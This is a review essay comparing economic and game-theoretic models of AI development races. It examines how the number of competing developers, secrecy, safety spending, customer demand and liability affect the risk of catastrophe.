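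Han and colleagues varied the number of developers, *N*. In a short race, safe work spreads only if the setback risk exceeds 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N* and *s* is the speed advantage of unsafe work. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.88 with three, 0.92 with four and 0.94 with five. In this model, fewer rivals means less pressure to be unsafe, because each extra developer makes it more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had people play a two-player version of the game, so it did not test the effect of group size. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play in groups of three to five, and unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with group size.

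The simulations use a population of 100 developers, and the formulas for the thresholds assume a large population, which is a problem for applying them to an oligopoly. The paper does not report results for a population of five, but solving its equations for two-developer races at that size gives a threshold of about 0.85, up from 0.78. The threshold rises because working safely is an advantage only against other safe developers, and a developer cannot race against itself. When half the developers are safe, a safe developer has 49 safe opponents out of a possible 99 in a population of 100, but only one out of a possible three in a population of four.

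With only two developers, one safe and one unsafe, the safe one never competes against another safe one. When the prize outweighs everything else, unsafe work then has the advantage unless a setback is certain. The same is true if the whole population is five developers in a single race, because the safe ones win nothing as long as at least one is unsafe. This case is closer to the position of the frontier developers.

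This bleak result depends on the questionable assumption that if the winner has a setback, the prize disappears rather than passing to a careful developer still in the race. In a real market, a failed company's customers usually go elsewhere. With only four or five developers, each survivor could expect to gain a good part of that business, so the model leaves out a reason to stay careful.

Chance also plays a larger part in a small population. In the model, a new strategy that starts with one developer and is no better or worse than the old one takes over with probability 1/*Z*, which is 1 percent among 100 developers and 20 percent among five. If the new strategy is slightly worse, so that at every step it is 1.1 times as likely to lose a developer as to gain one, it still takes over about 16 percent of the time among five developers, but only about once in 140,000 times among 100. In the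 short race, differences in payoff are usually much larger than this, so chance matters less.

### A few well-connected firms

In Han's model, any developer can race against and imitate any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers in networks, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. It leaves out the conditional strategy, so every developer is either always safe or always unsafe.

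Arranging the developers on a grid, with four neighbours each, made hardly any difference. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most members have few, greatly reduced unsafe work in the short race. The hubs tended to be safe, and others copied them. In the long race, these networks encouraged unsafe work where it would raise developers' earnings, and occasionally where it would not.

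Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In the short race, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone. In the long race, converting just the largest hub, one developer in a thousand, usually made the whole population safe.

Four or five frontier developers that all compete with one another are not a scale-free network with hubs, because each has the same number of rivals. They resemble the fully connected population, in which unsafe work spread most easily, although the simulated populations were much larger, with between 100 and 1,024 members. The leading developers might be hubs in a wider network that includes the many smaller companies that build on or imitate their models, and a careful leader could then influence those companies.

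Even there, the hubs' influence comes from their total payoff. A hub earns winnings from many races, so its neighbours see a very successful developer and copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit of the network almost vanished. A careful AI company's caution would therefore spread in this way only if the company were visibly more successful than its imitators, not just better known.

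## Race models that vary the number of rivals

The developers in Han's model copy whatever has worked well for others. In four other models, developers look ahead, and each makes its best choice given what its rivals will do. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Developers don't grow or close in these models either, so the results concern adaptation within firms.

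All four models let the number of developers vary, so they can be used to compare a duopoly with an industry of five. Each model either implies or assumes that the danger starts with the second developer, because a lone developer has nobody to overtake. The models differ on whether a third, fourth or fifth developer increases the danger.

### Giving up safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that the first true AI will be so powerful that only the winner of the race matters. Their race works as follows:

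- Each of *n* developers has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The developer with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI, and the others stop.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A developer's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster. Here *e* is enmity. It is 0 if the developer doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

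The maximum capability, *μ*, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A developer that drops every precaution adds one point to its score. That point outweighs any difference in capability if capabilities run from 0 to 0.1, but it is only a tenth of the range if they run from 0 to 10.

In the simplest version, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a developer cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *δ*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds *δ* to the risk of disaster, but only if that developer wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each developer chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. Extra rivals make each developer less careful because it is less likely to win, so its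 own safety cuts are less likely to cause a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for developers that know only their own capability, and for developers that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each developer knows | Two developers, *μ* = 1 | Five developers, *μ* = 1 | Two developers, *μ* = 4 | Five developers, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
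| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Extra developers never lower the risk in the top and bottom rows, but they can in the middle row when skill matters enough. A developer that knows it is strong has little reason to cut corners, so the danger comes from a weak developer that happens to win, and a weak developer seldom beats four others. At this level of enmity, five developers are safer than two once *μ* passes about 3.8, although the risk is then only about 5 percent in either case, so there is little risk left to remove. Adding more developers can also raise the risk again. At *μ* = 4, it is about 3 percent with three or four developers, but 6 percent with six.

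Frontier developers publish test scores and sell models that their rivals can try. Developers know less about one another's unreleased work, but their situation is probably closer to the bottom row than the middle one. If so, extra rivals raise the risk even where skill matters greatly.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays the firm's arrival at AGI.

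In these models, splitting the same total resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. As an invented example, suppose an industry has 100 units to spend, split equally among its firms. Two firms that each put 60 percent into speed spend a total of 60 units on it and have 20 each left for safety. If four firms share the 100 units and competition pushes each to put 80 percent into speed, total spending on speed rises to 80 units and each firm has only 5 left for safety. AGI then arrives sooner, but the winner has done a quarter as much safety work.

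The model also has a critical market size. Firms in markets below that size can expect to gain from AGI, but in larger markets they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

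Another example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI brings its builder 10 if all goes well, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. Building AGI is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, even to the winner. One of four equal racers has a one-in-four chance at the expected prize of 8 and bears the full expected loss of 20, so its position is worth 2 − 20, or −18. If it drops out and the other three carry on at the same risk, its position is worth −20. It therefore stays in, although all four would be better off if nobody raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related problem, in which developers undervalue waiting because they fear coming second.

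Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom only when the market is below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, firms in a market with few players may use the extra resources for safety as well as capability. A firm that expects to gain from AGI has a reason to invest in safety, because doom would take away that gain. Above the critical size, extra resources raise the risk, probably because a firm that expects to lose from AGI has more to gain from improving its chance of winning the prize.

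A cap on computing power could therefore help when there are many rivals and do harm when there are few. The critical number presumably depends on how large the prize is and how dangerous AGI would be, so we cannot tell from the model whether today's few frontier developers are above or below it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters, even though it adds a competitor.

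### When two rivals are the worst case

A year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In his model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. For AI, he suggests, looseness could mean how much autonomy the system has. Looser restraint makes a system more competitive, but if any developer loosens it past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

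The developer with the loosest restraints therefore determines the risk for all of them. Any other developer with tighter restraints can loosen them to that level and gain strength without adding to the danger, so in equilibrium all choose the same level. That level depends only on the developer that most wants to win, however much the others fear a catastrophe.

For the developers to settle on a given level short of no restraint at all, the following condition must hold:

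((*N* − 1) / *N*²) × *απ* / (1 + *π*/*N*) ≤ *ε*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *N* is the number of developers.
- *π* is the value of winning to the developer that wants it most, on a scale where surviving without winning is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1.
- *α* measures how decisive an advantage is. A developer that is 10 percent stronger than its only rival wins 52 percent of the time if *α* is 1 and 72 percent if *α* is 10.
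- *ε* is the survival elasticity, the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when everyone loosens restraints by 1 percent. If that chance falls from 0.6 to 0.588, which is a fall of 2 percent, *ε* is 2.

The left side measures how tempted a developer is to go a little further than the others. The greater the temptation, the more dangerous another step has to be before developers stop.

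With *π* = 0.1 and *α* = 10, so that the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the left side is 0.238 for two developers, 0.215 for three and 0.183 for four, which makes the duopoly the worst case. With *π* = 10 and *α* = 1, the figures are 0.417, 0.513 and 0.536, and the duopoly is the best of the three.

Two effects of an extra rival explain the difference. A small step ahead is less likely to win against several opponents than against one, which weakens the temptation to take one. But each developer also has a smaller chance of the prize, and so less to lose if a catastrophe destroys it. When the prize is small compared with survival, the second effect hardly matters, because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". A duopoly is worse than three rivals only if *π* is below 1, meaning that winning is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe. Setting the left side for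 two developers equal to that for *N* shows more generally that a duopoly is worse than *N* rivals if *π* is below *N* − 2, so it is worse than five rivals if *π* is below 3.

Polborn considers *π* < 1 a mild assumption. Someone with a *π* of exactly 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the contest and a catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse if the catastrophe were human extinction. A company that considered only its own money might accept, since it can lose no more than it owns, while the prize could be many times larger. Whether a duopoly is the worst case may therefore depend on whether executives consider their own survival or only the company's finances.

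In Polborn's worked example, the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. With *π* at 0.1 and *α* at 10, the least risky equilibrium for two developers has a 19 percent chance of catastrophe. The condition above ensures only that no developer would gain from a small change in looseness. Checking larger changes as well gives about 18 percent for three developers and 17 percent for four, so risk still falls as developers are added. If the third developer values winning twice as much as the first two, the risk is instead about 30 percent. How much a newcomer values winning can therefore matter much more than the addition of another competitor. Unlike the public developer in the 2026 paper, a cautious newcomer could not set an example in this model, because it would do best to relax its restraints to match everyone else's.

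All these figures describe the best equilibrium. Dropping every restraint is also always an equilibrium, because a developer that adopts restraints alone loses strength without making anyone safer. If *α* is high enough, dropping every restraint is the only equilibrium for any number of rivals above one.

### How much faster three developers go than one would choose

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes a timeline, which Polborn's model lacks. The timeline covers what he calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

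Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the developer chooses a constant share for capability research. Slower capability research gives safety research more time to make advanced models less dangerous. If any developer causes a catastrophe, all of them lose their entire value. Otherwise, each keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize three times as large. The earlier a developer finishes relative to its rivals, the more likely it is to win the prize.

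| Who decides | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule sets the research share that is best for the developers jointly, without counting harm to anyone else. It nearly stops capability research. The takeoff still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers decide.

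These results describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The figures of 18 months, 75 percent and three companies are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then works out how strongly the contest must reward speed for that to be their best choice. A one-year lead would have to multiply a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The model therefore shows what incentives would lead three developers to take 18 months, but it cannot show that they would take that long.

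For some inputs, no reward for speed makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium, so the contest cannot be fitted. This happens if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 11.8 percent. It also happens if a 12-month pause for safety work would leave the risk above about 49 percent (the baseline assumes 40), or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having powerful models in use rather than from training stronger ones.

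The developers keep racing in these cases. With a 12-month takeoff and the baseline reward for speed, they race at the 95 percent maximum. When the risk is very low, impatience and indifference to rivals' losses alone push them past 50 percent, without any contest. This second failure occurs across a range of risk that many experts consider realistic. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, though the surveys did not cover a takeoff at full speed.

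### The contest and the shared hazard

Developers in Gan's model hurry because they want to win the contest, and because each bears only part of the shared hazard, the risk of catastrophe that it creates for everyone. To separate the two, Gan asks how much safer an extra month of delay must make the takeoff before a developer will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, delay costs the developers only the time value of money, *r*, so the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month. A racing developer's hurdle is

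*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*m*

where *κ* is how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning and *m* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the first term, *r* is multiplied by *N* because each developer counts only one *N*th of the hazard that its speed adds. The second term is the contest. With three developers they come to 0.75 and 7.5 percent, so the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month after rounding, 33 times as high as under the common rule.

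The contest's share of the added risk depends on whether Gan removes it first or second. If he removes it first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the hazard it creates, the probability falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every reason for hurrying, including the prize.

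The average over both orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent. The 7.5 in the hurdle is also largely a result of the fitting. Gan assumed a research share and set the strength of the contest to account for whatever part of it the other forces did not, so the contest was bound to look large in that sum.

Making a lead more or less decisive has about the same effect as changing the number of rivals. If the contest is half as sensitive to speed, three developers take 29.4 months with a 49 percent risk, slightly better than the result for two developers in the table. If it is twice as sensitive, the risk with three developers reaches the 95 percent maximum, as it does with four or five. For customers, a lead in AI may not be very decisive. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman said that switching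 between Claude and ChatGPT is so far relatively easy, and that it is far from certain that AI will be a winner-takes-most market. He made an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough. A developer that sells mainly to security agencies may therefore face a fiercer race than one that sells to offices.

In Gan's model, more safety work lowers the risk, but developers respond by racing harder. If every developer must use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, capability research rises to 75 percent and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Adding a common limit on speed would lower the risk to 4.1 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it does not slow the race in the model.

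One developer's restraint does not reduce the risk much either. If only one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the others cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction expected if the rule bound all three. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the 2026 model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down when one firm convincingly commits to more caution. In Gan's model, slight restraint by one developer does not change rivals' pace at the baseline values, and it makes them speed up if the prize is smaller.

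### If every developer published its findings

In Gan's model, developers could also reach the coordinated pace without a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would then all work from the same frontier. A developer that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself, so no one could get ahead and there would be no contest.

Full publication would also remove the other force. With three equal developers, an increase in one developer's research would advance the common frontier, shorten that developer's wait and add to the shared hazard by a third as much as the same increase by all three. Each developer would therefore weigh the benefit against the danger in the same proportions as under an industry-wide rule. Removing only the contest leaves each developer putting 0.33 percent of its computing power into capability research, while full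 publication lowers the average to 0.06 percent, the same as under the industry-wide rule.

The argument depends on complete and immediate publication. Gan points out that a delay gives the publishing developer a head start, that research kept private restores the incentive to race, and that foreign rivals can read what domestic ones publish. Releasing a model's weights discloses much less, since the developer need not reveal how it trained the model or what it has learned since. The race model also covers only catastrophes caused by an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the calculation leaves out people who misuse published methods.

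Full publication would also remove differences in capability, which are one basis for selection between firms. Developers could still compete on price or service, but none could win customers by skimping on safety to build a better model.

### Why the models disagree

Polborn finds that extra rivals can make developers more careful, while Gan's main results have them racing harder with each arrival. Yet the two models treat the temptation to get ahead in almost the same way. The part of Polborn's condition that depends on the prize and the number of rivals simplifies to

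(*N* − 1)*π* / (*N*² + *Nπ*)

The same expression appears in a second version of Gan's model, in which each developer creates a fixed amount of hazard regardless of how many rivals it has. Gan's prize of three times the basic value corresponds to *π* = 3. The expression then equals 0.30 for two developers, 0.33 for three, 0.32 for four and 0.30 for five, so the temptation is greatest with three developers.

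Gan's main version multiplies this by *N*, which gives 0.60 for two developers and 1.50 for five. It does so because it assumes that a fixed amount of hazard is divided among the developers, so each creates less when a rival enters. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, not to estimate physical risk. A real newcomer would leave the existing developers' models as dangerous as before, which is a reason to prefer the second version when judging how each developer will behave.

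In that version, the total risk still rises with the number of developers in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers, because each adds its own chance of a catastrophe. In Polborn's model, all the developers face the same unknown threshold, so five at the same level of looseness are no more dangerous than one. If each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 23 percent if the chances are independent, but 5 percent if all five would fail for the same reason.

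AI developers are probably somewhere between these extremes. They reuse one another's methods, so a flaw in a shared training technique could affect all of them. A stolen model or a badly run test is more likely to be an accident at a single company, and the chance of such an accident rises with the number of companies.

The models also differ in whether a new firm adds resources to the race. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm has fewer resources when there are more firms. In Gan's model, every developer brings its own computing power. The first assumption fits a period when chips and researchers are scarce and a new company has to take them from the others. The second fits better when a new company attracts investment that would not otherwise have gone into AI.

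All four models take the number of developers as given. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) let the contest determine the number and find that it stays small. The four models also leave out much of what happens during a race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) observes that a static race like the one in Armstrong and colleagues raises no questions about who can see what or about coordination over time. These questions are central to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance.

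The table sets the assumptions beside the effect of adding rivals to an industry that already has two.

| Model | What each developer chooses | Where the catastrophe comes from | What a newcomer leaves unchanged | Effect of more rivals on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up for a better chance of winning | The winner's AI | The range of capabilities and the level of enmity | Up; can go down if each developer knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal |
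| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | AGI built with too little safety work | The industry's total resources | Up |
| Polborn | How loosely to restrain its technology | The loosest developer passing a common threshold | The value of winning and how decisive an advantage is | Down if *π* is below 1; otherwise up at first, then down |
| Gan, main version | What share of computing power goes to capability research | Any developer | Each developer's computing power, and total hazard at a given common pace | Up, until research reaches its maximum |
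| Gan, second version | The same | Any developer | Each developer's computing power, and its own hazard at a given pace | Up in the cases calculated, though each developer may slow down |

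## Models in which rivals restrain themselves or safety pays

In the race models above, each developer chooses its pace or its precautions once and cannot respond later to what a rival does. Real developers can watch one another and change speed, and their customers may prefer a safer product. Either could give a developer that cares only about profit a reason to hold back.

### A safety threshold that keeps moving

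In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like. The game has these rules:

- Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and development costs nothing.
- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
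- There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard of disaster, which may grow with the distance.
- Racing makes a firm's own profit grow at rate *α* and its rival's profit shrink at rate *β*, which is smaller than *α*.
- A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

A pause does not end the danger at once, because models already above the threshold stay hazardous until safety catches up.

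A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where the two firms stand:

- Level firms below the threshold race up to it, then advance along it at speed *g* without any risk.
- Level firms somewhat above the threshold pause until safety catches up. If they are so far above it that waiting would cost them more than racing, they race.
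- A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader waits for it, races a little further first, or never waits, whichever pays best.

### Three levels of danger

Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs in the hazard that determine which strategies can be equilibria. Suppose, for illustration, that racing adds 40 percent a year to a firm's own profit and takes 20 percent a year from its rival's. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

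| Hazard | In the example | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 10% a year | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 10% to 20% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 20% a year | No | Yes |

Each firm's profit grows by 20 percent a year (40 − 20) if both race, and by 10 percent if both pace, because pacing halves their speed. The extra 10 points of growth are worth the danger to the firms when the hazard is below 10 percent. Pacing cannot last when the hazard is that low, because either firm could race alone and do at least as well as if both raced.

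The upper cutoff is the hazard above which a leader does better by pacing even if its rival never slows down. Pacing halves the leader's 40 percent growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 20 percent, avoiding it is worth more than the lost growth, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, the firms may either pace or race. At a hazard of 15 percent and a discount rate of 25 percent, joint pacing is worth 6.7 times a firm's initial yearly profit and joint racing is worth 5 times, so both firms prefer joint pacing. But if they start level, neither can bring it about alone, because a rival that keeps racing pushes the frontier past the threshold anyway.

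Fiercer rivalry lowers the bottom of this middle range. When each firm's progress does more damage to the other, the two gain less by racing together, so pacing becomes possible at a lower hazard. Fiercer competition can therefore help restraint, provided that the firms can coordinate.

Even a hazard in the lowest range may be alarming. At a hazard of 9 percent a year, firms that race have a 59 percent chance of disaster within ten years. They race because they count only their own profits. If they also counted losses to the public, pacing would be easier to sustain.

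Even when the hazard is high, firms that would have paced from the threshold may race once they are far beyond it. In the example with a hazard of 25 percent, level firms still race if safety would need more than about two and a half years to catch up with them. The danger continues while they wait, so waiting that long leaves them worse off than going on.

Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive, because a firm that paces can advance as fast as safety does and so gives up less growth. If safety advanced at three-quarters of the maximum speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 5 and 10 percent. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers respond to extra safety work by racing harder.

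These results cover firms that respond only to current positions. Firms that also remember the past can threaten to race forever if any firm stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing exactly when each firm values pacing at least as much as racing. But such firms can also cooperate without removing the danger. If racing raises profits fast enough to outweigh the hazard and the discount rate, they can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

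### What a rival cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh represent the secrecy of unreleased models with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Until the capability is deployed, the rival cannot see it, and it earns nothing and poses no danger.

A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheat has a lead, which it keeps until a disaster because both firms now move at full speed. A longer lag means a bigger lead and a stronger temptation to cheat.

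Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's equations for the example gives a maximum lag of about four years at a hazard of 15 percent and eight months at 11 percent. If every rate in the example, including the hazard, were five times as high, these limits would be a fifth as long. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, although joint racing also passes the weaker equilibrium test that they use for this version.

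They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to a resident evaluator from METR or another outside body that assesses AI models. The assumption that unreleased models are harmless probably makes secrecy look less dangerous than it is. A model that could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use would put everyone at risk before any rival knew it existed.

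In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, the delay is in learning that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes only from advancing. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival were level with it and not advancing. If each firm learns this only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the risk. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster.

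Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped does not always encourage firms to stop early. When each firm moderately suspects that the other is a type that never stops, better monitoring can at first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, because it makes waiting for proof that the rival has stopped a better choice than stopping without it. Early stopping returns only when detection becomes faster still.

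### From two firms to five

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms. Polborn finds that a duopoly can be the worst case, so results for two firms may not hold for five. Pacing can be permanent only if every firm finds it at least as valuable as racing. If firms differ, any firm that gains more from racing can break the arrangement, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a firm. A leader would also have to let several followers catch up instead of one, and it is unclear whether it would still wait.

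The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to larger groups if every firm sees when another stops. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it, and the last one left has no reason to go on. But the limit can rise with the number of firms. In one of the paper's examples, firms divide a market according to how advanced they are. The example's formula, extended to other numbers of firms with the paper's own figures, implies that a lone firm stops when the hazard reaches 0.3 per unit of time, while two firms may continue until it reaches 0.8 and five until it reaches 1.1. The limit is higher for five firms than for two because a firm with a fifth of the market has more customers left to win than a firm with half. Most of the increase comes with the second firm, as in several of the race models.

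### Customers, courts and regulators

Nobody in these models buys a product because it is safe. In most industries some people do, and Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, start from that fact in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They name three things that make responsible development pay:

- Market demand, if customers know how safe a product is, prefer safer ones and act on the preference. A careless company then sells less, charges less or loses its reputation.
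- Liability law, if people whom a product harms can make the company pay.
- Regulation, if it forbids careless products or fines the companies that sell them.

They suggest that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because customers, regulators and courts all make failures expensive. They expect each of these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, any more than passengers can inspect aviation software, and learning from accidents works poorly if the first serious one is irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their models are either, and may be overconfident. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can escape them by moving to another country. Courts may be too slow if one developer suddenly gets far ahead.

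Even weak incentives can matter, because they change how much a developer must trust its rivals. Let *p* be the probability that a rival will be careful. Askell and colleagues treat care as rational for a developer when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Here *a* is the developer's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if only the rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. If these payoffs are 10, 2, 8 and 5, the developer should be careful only when it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will be careful. If customers pay extra for safety, so that being careful alone earns 4 instead of 2, that threshold falls to 33 percent.

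The more rivals a developer has, the more it needs to trust each one. If a single careless developer can spoil the result and the developers decide independently, a developer with four rivals needs to be 88 percent confident that each will be careful to reach the original threshold of 60 percent confidence that all four will be. With the extra payment from customers, 76 percent confidence in each is enough.

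Coming first may also matter less than the argument assumes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants to a market can learn from the pioneer and often do better.

### A provider and its competing customers

Buyers who lose money when a model fails have a reason to pay for safety, and Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how far that reason goes. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers wrong legal advice about cancellations. The game has four stages:

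1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and the market sets their prices.

Accidents bring the firms fines and damage their reputations. Safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every firm but suits each firm's business less well than the firm's own training.

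Competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and it counts those sales as a gain although the industry as a whole gains nothing from the transfer. With *m* firms whose products are similar to degree *γ* (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), a firm's incentive to reduce accidents exceeds the industry's by a factor of

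(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

If *γ* is 0.5, the factor is 1.33 with two firms and 2.33 with five.

But an extra competitor doesn't necessarily make products safer, because a firm in a crowded market sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. In the same example, each of five firms has about 32 percent less incentive to reduce accidents than each of two. Competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they decided together, but each firm invests less as the number of firms grows.

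The provider may invest less in safety than would be best even for the industry. In the main model, it bears no accident costs and benefits from safety only through higher fees. If it has the same bargaining power as its customers and charges a flat subscription, it receives half the gain from its safety work. Its customers would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

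Frontier developers are mainly in the provider's position, so the encouraging result about competition applies to their business customers. A developer that also sells its own chatbot is partly in both positions.

In an informal extension, Tsoy argues that adding providers would lower fees and leave safety investment unchanged, because a rival only gives customers a better alternative when they bargain. This seems to overlook that a provider's incentive to invest grows with the number of firms it serves, and rival providers would divide those firms among themselves. Tsoy does expect less safety investment overall where firms use open-weight models, since no provider then pays for training that benefits all the firms.

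Making the provider share the firms' existing liability changes nothing in the model, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Adding new liability makes accident prevention more valuable, but it also makes the whole business less profitable and so reduces what everyone can gain from investing. The first effect is larger than the second when safety training can prevent most of the accidents.

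Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and models only lesser errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become rarer with more training data. In the model, safety training never makes a product less useful or delays its release, so a provider cannot fall behind its rivals by being careful.

### Harms to buyers and harms to everyone

In Tsoy's model, firms pay for safety because they bear the harm from their own accidents, whereas in the racing and pacing models a disaster harms every firm, whichever one causes it. The number of competitors can have different effects in the two cases, largely because of this difference in who bears the harm.

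| Who bears the harm | Example | Who has a reason to pay for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | An agency's chatbot gives wrong advice and the agency loses business | The buyer, if it can tell which model is safer |
| Outsiders | Someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without consent | Neither buyer nor seller, unless the law or public anger makes them |
| Everyone | A catastrophe that also destroys the industry | Each developer, up to the value of what it would lose itself |

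A market can price the harm in the first row. If an agency has a 5 percent chance each year of losing $100,000 by following bad advice, it should be willing to pay up to $5,000 a year more for a model that never gives bad advice. The example in the second row comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

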